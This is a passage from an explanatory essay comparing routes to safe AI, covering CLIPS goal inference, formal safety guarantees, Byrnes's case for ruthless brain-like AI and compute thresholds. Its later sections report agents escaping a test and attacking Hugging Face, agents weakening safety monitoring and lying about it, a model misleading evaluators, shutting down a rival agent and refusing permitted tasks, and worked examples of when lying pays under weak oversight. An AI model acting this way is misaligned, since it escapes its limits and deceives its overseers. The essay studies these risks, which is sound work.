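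Updating the weights after each task would be closer to what people do, but it tends to damage older abilities. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this catastrophic interference in 1989. In their experiment, a small network that had learned some addition facts rapidly lost them when trained on new ones. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples in with the new, but this takes far more than a handful of examples. Sutton and Javed are trying to build agents that keep learning without this problem. ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a model gets better from one level of a game to the next, but not whether it would remember the game a month later.

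## The safety case for explicit models of the world and of people

Lake and colleagues expected their approach to help with safety as well as with learning new tasks quickly, although fast learning doesn't make a machine safe. In 2017 they wrote that the risks from AI were not existential "for the foreseeable future", and that their approach was the best way to get machines that treat people well.

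Tenenbaum later co-authored a much more pessimistic paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It cites many prominent experts who think that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten human survival. It compares a conflict with a more intelligent system to a chess game between a novice and a grandmaster, and says the lack of convincing solutions suggests that the problem is fundamentally hard. A paper with 17 authors doesn't show how likely any one of them thinks a catastrophe is, but this one is hard to reconcile with the confidence of 2017. Its proposed solution still relies on explicit models.

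### Reading the machine's assumptions

Anyone can read a probabilistic program's assumptions in its code. The program for the tug-of-war story gave each player a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in a match, and anyone who thinks that is too high can change the number and run the program again. With a trained network, researchers first have to find out whether it represents injuries at all, much as they had to search for the board inside the Othello network. The code people read is also the code that produces the program's answer, whereas an LLM's explanation of its reasoning may not describe what determined its answer.

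This argument works best for programs that people write themselves, but people can't write one for everything. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-written models may never be accurate enough for systems that deal with human users or the world economy, and suggest having LLMs write the models. Tenenbaum's model synthesis architecture already does this. But then an opaque network chooses which variables the model includes. Suppose an LLM models a factory's plan to cut costs and leaves out the people who drink from the river downstream. Every line of the code could be readable and correct, and a reviewer who checked it all would notice the omission only if they thought of the river themselves.

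The English names in such code can also mislead. Tenenbaum notes that these names, such as one for an athlete's level of effort, get their formal meaning only from the program around them. A variable called "harm to the user" would look reassuring even if the program increased it only when the user complained.

The amount of code is another problem. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to check it has not kept up. Reviewers could ask other AI systems to look for hidden assumptions, but they would need a reason to trust those systems. Readable code has an advantage over a network's weights because people can inspect it carefully, but they still have to do that work.

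### Working out what someone wants

Someone puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A helpful assistant brings three of each, although the request doesn't mention a number. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that makes this kind of inference. It assumes that the person has a goal, has a rough plan for both of them to reach it, and mentions only part of that plan. CLIPS then works in four steps:

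1. For each possible goal, find a sensible plan for the person and the assistant together.
2. Calculate how well the person's movements fit that plan, allowing for imperfect choices.
3. Use an LLM to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say those words.
4. Combine these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and choose the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over the goals that are still possible.

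If the person's steps fit one goal three times as well as another, and their words fit it twice as well, the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of the first goal. CLIPS must leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still could conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

The main test was a puzzle in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with 100 people, with GPT-4V, and with versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only their actions.

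| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen actions that were the best help | Correlation with people's judgements of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 0.93 |
| People | 67% | 83% | – |
| Words only | 55% | 90% | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | 0.10 |

No system could reach 100% in the first column, because some puzzles don't contain enough information to determine the goal. CLIPS allowed for this uncertainty when a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, choosing the one that led to both of the gems the person might want. In a household simulator, it gave the true goal a probability of 63%, compared with 37% for the better of the two partial versions.

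The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about today's models, because GPT-4V dates from 2023 and was given only the last frame of the animations that people watched. CLIPS also had the advantage of a complete description of a tiny world. It checks every possible goal and plan, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say will stop working when there are too many. It also can't yet ask the person a question.

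Allowing for imperfect choices is useful for safety because people often act against their own goals by mistake. As with the woman in the corridor, one step the wrong way makes a goal less probable without ruling it out. However, this approach treats mistakes as random, and many are not. Someone who takes the long way home every day may enjoy the view or may not know about the shortcut. Both explanations fit the same walks, but they call for different help. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data cannot uniquely identify a person's preferences, however much a system collects, and that many methods for learning preferences are very sensitive to assumptions about how people behave.

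Even if a machine inferred a person's goal perfectly, it would not necessarily help them reach it. CLIPS is helpful because its designers instructed it to make the person's goal easier to reach. With the opposite instruction, the same inference would make it good at obstructing them. The hungry student in the earlier experiment walked to the far parking spot because he hoped to find a Mexican food truck there. A friend who worked this out would tell him that the truck had not come today. The owner of the Lebanese truck parked there might work out the same thing and keep quiet, hoping that the student would settle for Lebanese food after making the trip.

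GPT-5 could already anticipate opponents about as well as people do, so refusing to build explicit models of minds would not remove the danger of manipulation. The structured route needs a way to make the machine adopt the person's goal. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine and the person receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine then has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. CLIPS approximately solves a game of this kind. The approach still depends on the machine's assumptions about how people reveal their preferences, so the problem of the long walk home applies here too.

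### Proving that a plan is safe

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with reducing the collapse rate to less than 0.4% per decade, and they want AI safety to move from testing towards calculated guarantees in the same way. They propose combining a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

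A hypothetical warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. Its specification is that it must never be moving when it touches someone. If the maximum walking speed in its world model is 2 metres per second, the robot and a person can together cover at most 1.5 metres while it brakes. Braking whenever someone comes within 2 metres therefore meets the specification, with half a metre to spare.

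Dalrymple and colleagues recommend listing everything a person might do and proving that the machine is safe in every case. They prefer this to predicting what people will do, such as where they will walk, because a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself amount to a general AI.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that even small neural networks are far too large for today's tools to verify usefully. This would not matter in the warehouse, because the proof covers only the braking rule, and a network that nobody understands could do the rest of the steering. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI. Their argument therefore supports putting explicit world models around any powerful system, including an LLM, but gives no special reason to model the system itself on human intelligence.

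The more serious objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that people don't fully understand reality, so the world model may leave out something important. A child running at 4 metres per second would cover 2 metres while the robot braked, and the robot could hit her without violating anything in the proof. The robot's camera might also miss someone in dark clothing. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction isn't enough to make a world model safe, because errors in what a system observes, remembers or learns from feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

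Small errors add up over long plans. If the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a ten-step plan with a valid proof has at least a 99% chance of being safe. For a plan of 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to take over would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so accurate world models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan a hostile system might try, while the system needs only one that works. The system's own model of the world might also be unreadable. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model these are at least written down where people can challenge them.

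*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the limits on verifying AI safety are fundamental and would remain even with unlimited computing power. Responding to a similar argument, a reply to the LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. That answer is good for a lock or a braking rule, but much weaker for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who asked. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a complete theory of physics, determining whether a molecule is toxic would require a great deal of information about human cells.

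### What has become of the guarantees

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government funds. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the guarantees paper. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments to require powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

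The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast he expected them to have many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely by May 2026, and the programme was concentrating on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

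Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a computer's rules are far better known than a person's. In an earlier American military programme, software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, including attacks on a helicopter carrying people. Writing such proofs for large systems used to take too much skilled labour. AI can now write very long computer-checked proofs, so this part of the 2024 plan now looks much more realistic.

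The hard part is now getting the specification and the world model right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI systems translate plain language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, "get approval before deleting a record" might become a rule that approval must come at some point. A system could delete the record first and ask afterwards, and the proof that it followed the rule would still be valid. To catch such errors, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI find cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant.

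Blocking unsafe actions one at a time is not enough to make an agent safe. In one study covered by *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a system intercepted most of the individually unsafe actions of agents handling transactions, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and correct those models as they go. This would leave less work for human programmers, but it is a research plan and not yet a working general system.

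Dalrymple himself doubts that guarantees will come soon enough. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him saying the science needed to make advanced AI reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thinks the next best thing is to control the systems and limit the damage.

### Would a human-like machine surprise people less?

Tenenbaum says that LLMs generalise "only weakly and unpredictably" beyond their training data, and a supervisor has trouble guarding against failures that nobody expects. People have a lifetime of practice at guessing what other people will find difficult, so a machine that made human-like mistakes should be easier to supervise. High accuracy doesn't ensure that a machine's mistakes are human-like. The video model scored almost the same as people but disagreed with them on a quarter of the scenes. CLIPS is more human-like, at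 least in its puzzles, because its uncertainty about a person's goal closely follows people's own.

Predicting a machine's mistakes is easier than predicting what it will do when its interests conflict with someone else's, and the way people behave in such conflicts is not reassuring. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that even a robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, imagination and the ability to keep learning, because nobody could tell it in advance how to handle every situation. The same abilities would allow it to deceive, disobey and do harm, and years of learning could erase the good behaviour it started with. Minai thinks developers should expect no more from such machines than from well-behaved people, whose conduct is almost always acceptable to almost everyone.

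That standard is less reassuring for a machine than for a person, because a machine can make far more decisions. If one decision in 10,000 is seriously unacceptable, a person who makes ten important decisions a day will make a bad one about every three years, while a system that makes ten million a day will make 1,000 bad ones daily.

Minai also thinks that any generally intelligent agent needs drives such as self-preservation, from which others such as dominance-seeking develop. Supporters of the structured route could reasonably answer that they want to copy how people model the world and can leave out the wish for power. But a planner without that wish can still lie. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for completing a sale, and expects to succeed 70% of the time if it tells the truth and 90% if it lies. Lying is worth 9 points on average and honesty 7, so the machine will lie unless its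 designers give lying a penalty of more than 2. Tenenbaum includes social norms and moral frameworks among the things that people value when they plan, but he does not explain how to give a machine those values reliably.

### The missing test

Nobody has yet built a structured system capable enough to test whether explicit models of the world and of people make powerful AI safer. CLIPS helps simulated people in small, fully described worlds. Tenenbaum calls his work on combining language models with probabilistic programs "still very preliminary". The proofs that have survived real attacks cover conventional software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but says they "remain challenging to construct".

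The machines that became powerful after 2017 came mostly from scaling, and some have behaved in ways their developers did not intend. This weakens the prediction about the foreseeable future, but it doesn't refute the claim that explicit models would produce machines that treat people better, because those machines were not built that way. Researchers could begin testing that claim now on systems in which an LLM writes the world model. For example, they could tell the LLM to leave out a harmful side effect and measure how often human reviewers notice.

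## The safety case for systems trained on human text

Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind researcher, thinks today's way of building AI might be safer than one based on the brain. He told the publication Transformer that a network trained to predict a huge sample of human writing also picks up a rough version of the values in it. Those values average out to something fairly normal, which developers can adjust to make the model honest and helpful. He suggests the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by selling LLMs first, because a system that learned only from its own experience would not start with those values.

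In an early OpenAI experiment, researchers rewarded agents for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and the agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished. An LLM has at least been trained on thousands of descriptions of races, which convey that the goal is to finish.

Human writing also includes fraud, cruelty and a lot of fiction about murderous robots, so a model won't necessarily pick up the best of it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, made death threats. Marblestone claims only that text gives developers a better starting point than a blank slate. He doesn't oppose brain research, and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*), he argued that AI researchers have neglected the brain's many built-in training signals.

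### Why a brain-like learner might be ruthless

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed case that a brain-like machine would be dangerous. When the podcast host Liron Shapira pressed him in early 2026 for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, he said 90%, with many caveats.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) writes that an AI able to run a company for years can't be acting at random, and he sees only two practical explanations for its skill. It could imitate what skilled people do in similar situations, or it could search for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks LLMs get almost all of their ability from imitation. Pretraining makes a network write what a person would have written, so it picks up human habits and norms along with the skills.

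*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that people learn from one another differently from systems trained on human text. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing gets you ice cream and that nobody minds. That is a reason to join the queue only if they already want ice cream. Most people also want to fit in, but Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives, which a machine would lack unless somebody built them in. Understanding other minds does not replace those drives, since hunters and soldiers use that understanding to kill.

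Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a world model from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards. Together they perform a kind of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and chooses plans it predicts will be rewarding.

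Marblestone described to Patel a theory, which he calls very speculative, of how such crude rewards could come to govern complicated feelings. People may flinch by instinct when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, and eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger it. In the same way, people might come to feel shame at annoying an eminent scientist, even though they evolved no instinct about scientists.

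Programmers who built a machine like this would have to write its steering subsystem as a reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to write. A capable planner rewarded for making people happy might drug them. Penalties for bad behaviour are also flawed, because they apply only when someone notices. Suppose the machine gains 3 points from a lie but loses 20 if a reviewer catches it. When the chance of getting caught is 50%, lying yields 3 − 10 = −7 points on average, but when the chance is 5%, it yields 3 − 1 = 2. The training would teach the machine to lie when nobody is likely to find out.

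He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, since people have brains of this sort and manage to be kind. He guesses that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what that code is.

The weakest part of the argument is its sharp division between imitating people and pursuing goals. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay pointed out that people pursue goals too, so a network that imitated them well enough might copy their restraint along with their ambition. Byrnes replied that a system making discoveries on its own for centuries would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only workable test would be success at achieving goals, and that this test would gradually displace whatever the system had learned from people. He may be right over centuries, but his argument gives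 little basis for estimating how fast the human influence would fade over the next few years.

### How sudden it could be

Byrnes also argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that brain-like AI could become powerful with very little warning. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah, and the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists, and that researchers may find it.

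Once they do, he guesses, training a machine to human level might take roughly the computing power of one gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years, or possibly no time at all. He reasons that a machine without human text to imitate has to reach human understanding on its own, and whatever got it that far should take it further. AlphaZero, for instance, needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it.

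Nobody can check these numbers, because nobody has built such a machine. AlphaZero could also play games quickly in a perfect simulator, while a machine learning to run a business has to wait for customers to respond. The existing alternatives to LLMs have needed a lot of data. V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video. Transformer quotes the head of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, comparing today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, and adds that they will need much more data to make a leap like the one LLMs made after GPT-2.

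Byrnes has argued about this with Dileep George, who studies how to build AI on the principles of the cortex and joined DeepMind in 2022. They agree that LLMs are the wrong kind of system for the most powerful AI. George compares LLMs to airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. But George said on a podcast that people can keep strong AI as a tool, and that they will notice problems and adapt as it gradually improves.

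In a written reply, Byrnes urged him to work out how to give such a machine good motives before working out how to make it intelligent. Byrnes accepts that progress will be gradual, but expects almost everyone to ignore the new systems until they outdo LLMs. A system that can escape human control might follow a couple of years later, or immediately. Danger can also build up without visible trouble, since people planning a coup usually wait until they expect to win. Byrnes thinks competition would make it hard to keep AI as a tool, because a firm that checked every decision would lose to one that let its AI start thousands of businesses unsupervised.

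### What carries over to Tenenbaum's approach

Byrnes's argument applies only in part to the structured route, because the machine he fears differs from the one Tenenbaum wants to build. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes names Tenenbaum among the people who would reject his view that the cortex learns from scratch.

Intuitive psychology doesn't solve the problem of choosing goals, because someone still has to decide what Tenenbaum's ideal agent counts as a benefit. This is a serious difficulty for Lake and colleagues' hope that machines with a human-like understanding of people will treat them well.

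Programmers might find it easier to specify goals for a structured system than for one that learned everything from scratch. The latter would have what Byrnes calls a giant unlabelled world model, with no entry marked "person" for a programmer to refer to. A system that started with an explicit model of people would have such an entry, and an assistant like CLIPS can take its goal from the person it is helping. This advantage would last only as long as the model stayed accurate. Byrnes expects a brain-like machine to keep changing its ideas as it runs, and a structured system that wrote its own programs would do the same.

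Byrnes's prediction of a sudden jump applies least well to the structured route. He expects the jump because he thinks a single learning method produces nearly all of human intelligence. If intelligence instead needs many separate parts, researchers will probably add them one at a time, and other people will see the machines improve. However, supporters of the structured route also want machines that learn from little data, so if they succeed, their systems might need little computing power too. Current hybrids don't raise this worry because they depend on LLMs that were very expensive to train.

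The argument applies much more directly to the learned-abilities route. Byrnes has made the same objection to LeCun's plans and, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, to Silver and Sutton's. He criticizes Silver and Sutton for writing as if they already know roughly how to make such agents obey people or care about them.

### How text-trained systems behaved in 2026

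In everyday use, LLM agents have mostly behaved as one would expect from Marblestone's argument. Shapira, a pessimist about AI, said that using Claude Code had changed his mind a little. He had expected that even an AI asked to make coffee would be hard to restrain, but Claude Code did what he asked, stopped, and waited for the next instruction.

There have also been serious failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, they reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in the testing environment, including a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI said the incident showed that it needed to strengthen its model's alignment as well as its security. In August, OpenAI and two outside firms published technical reports on the attack, which Forlini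 (2026) covers in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters revealed it, and called this misalignment too. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*, the company said there was no clear standard for reporting such cases. The public record is therefore probably incomplete.

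METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) scores known cases by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the listed agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all. This became less reassuring in October, when ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents had then falsely denied it.

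These incidents show that text-trained agents sometimes deceive people, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia, 2026) describes some of the reasons. In tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent. It also refused some permitted tasks because it judged them unethical, which suggests that it has learned human norms but doesn't always apply them as its developers want.

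METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October. According to a heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. In its review, METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. This counts against Marblestone's argument, because if METR is right, the safety record will become less reassuring as the models improve, whatever norms they learned from text.

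Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to what they do. Even so, scaled systems have produced far more safety evidence than any others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in which all four companies took part. The year's events also give George some support, because limited failures came first and people had a chance to respond. But they may not have responded well enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over what he saw as a lack of care across the industry, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

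### Less imitation and more reward

Developers train the models of 2026 to imitate human text, but they also use a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards success however the model achieves it. The models' record is therefore an imperfect test of whether imitation makes AI safe.

Byrnes argues that training on human feedback can't distinguish a model that is cooperative from one that will cooperate only until it sees a better option, because the two look the same. Pretraining makes the second kind unlikely, since people who write in a friendly way are seldom hiding a ruthless plan. Reinforcement learning for results has no such bias towards sincerity. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones did. Some of this came from faulty training tasks that models could pass by cheating. Developers can fix those tasks, but he doubts that they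 can remove the effect completely.

In 2025 Byrnes still thought that imitation explained about 99% of what LLMs can do. He gave made-up chances that a model will produce a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning. Pretraining improves the chances by a factor of 10⁴⁷ and later training by a factor of only 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. But these figures measure how hard it is to find a proof among all possible strings of text, not what goals the model has. A factor of 300 could easily turn a rare habit of cheating into a common one. Byrnes says that if reinforcement learning grows enough, people should worry more about LLMs deceiving them.

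Later events have made Byrnes's view of LLMs harder to defend. He expected imitation to keep them close to existing human knowledge, and in 2025 he gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite enormous rewards. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. Byrnes could answer that his real test is much harder, namely whether a sealed-off population of LLMs could build up new sciences over centuries as people did.

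LLMs' successes in mathematics do not make them safer. Byrnes argued that LLMs could get far beyond human knowledge only through goal-directed search, which he thinks makes systems ruthless. If he is right, these successes are a reason for more concern, but if imitation can go further than he thought, they fit Marblestone's view quite well. Either way, the contrast between a model that absorbs human norms and one that learns from reward is less sharp than it was in 2024, because many systems now do both. How they behave may depend on the balance between the two.

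### What rules about computing power would miss

Training a leading LLM takes thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them and a lot of electricity. Few companies can afford this, so a government can find out who is doing it. Some laws use the amount of computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

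The machine Byrnes describes would fall far below both the European and Californian thresholds. He guesses that it would need a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. Training Chinchilla, an LLM from that year, took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. A thousandth of that is 5.9 × 10²⁰, which is 1/17,000 of the European threshold and 1/170,000 of the Californian one. A graphics card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would complete that many in 68 days.

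The conclusion would hold even if his guess were much too low. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the human brain's computation as an upper limit. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain. Twenty years at that rate comes to 6.3 × 10²³ operations, about a sixteenth of the European threshold.

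Byrnes therefore thinks knowing where all the large data centres are would help only slightly. He expects tens of thousands of people to be able to train such a machine once the method is public, and thinks it is hopeless to police researchers who experiment with small models and post their results online. He also fears that campaigns against LLMs could backfire, because scientists working on more dangerous replacements can say they dislike LLMs too. A law could regulate systems based on what they can do instead of how much computation they used, but a machine that keeps learning might lack an ability when tested and gain it a month later.

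Computing power is still worth monitoring while the most capable systems depend on it. But it is already a less reliable guide than it was, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A government that relied on it alone would be assuming that nobody will find the much more efficient way to learn that supporters of the other two routes are looking for.

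The table compares the three routes as they stood in December 2026. The entries on warning time are rough judgements.

| | Structured route | Scaling route | Learned-abilities route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Designers write them, or the system infers them from the person it helps | Human text, then feedback and rewards for success | A reward function, or a goal that people supply |
| Legibility | Good for small programs, worse when an LLM writes them | Poor, and visible reasoning is a weaker guide than before | Poor, and harder still if the system never stops learning |
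| Warning time | Probably years if researchers add parts one by one | Large training runs are visible, but progress is speeding up | Probably years for today's data-hungry systems; two years or less for Byrnes's brain-like AI |
| Available evidence | Small demonstrations such as CLIPS | Wide use, disclosed incidents and outside reviews | Games and short robot tasks |
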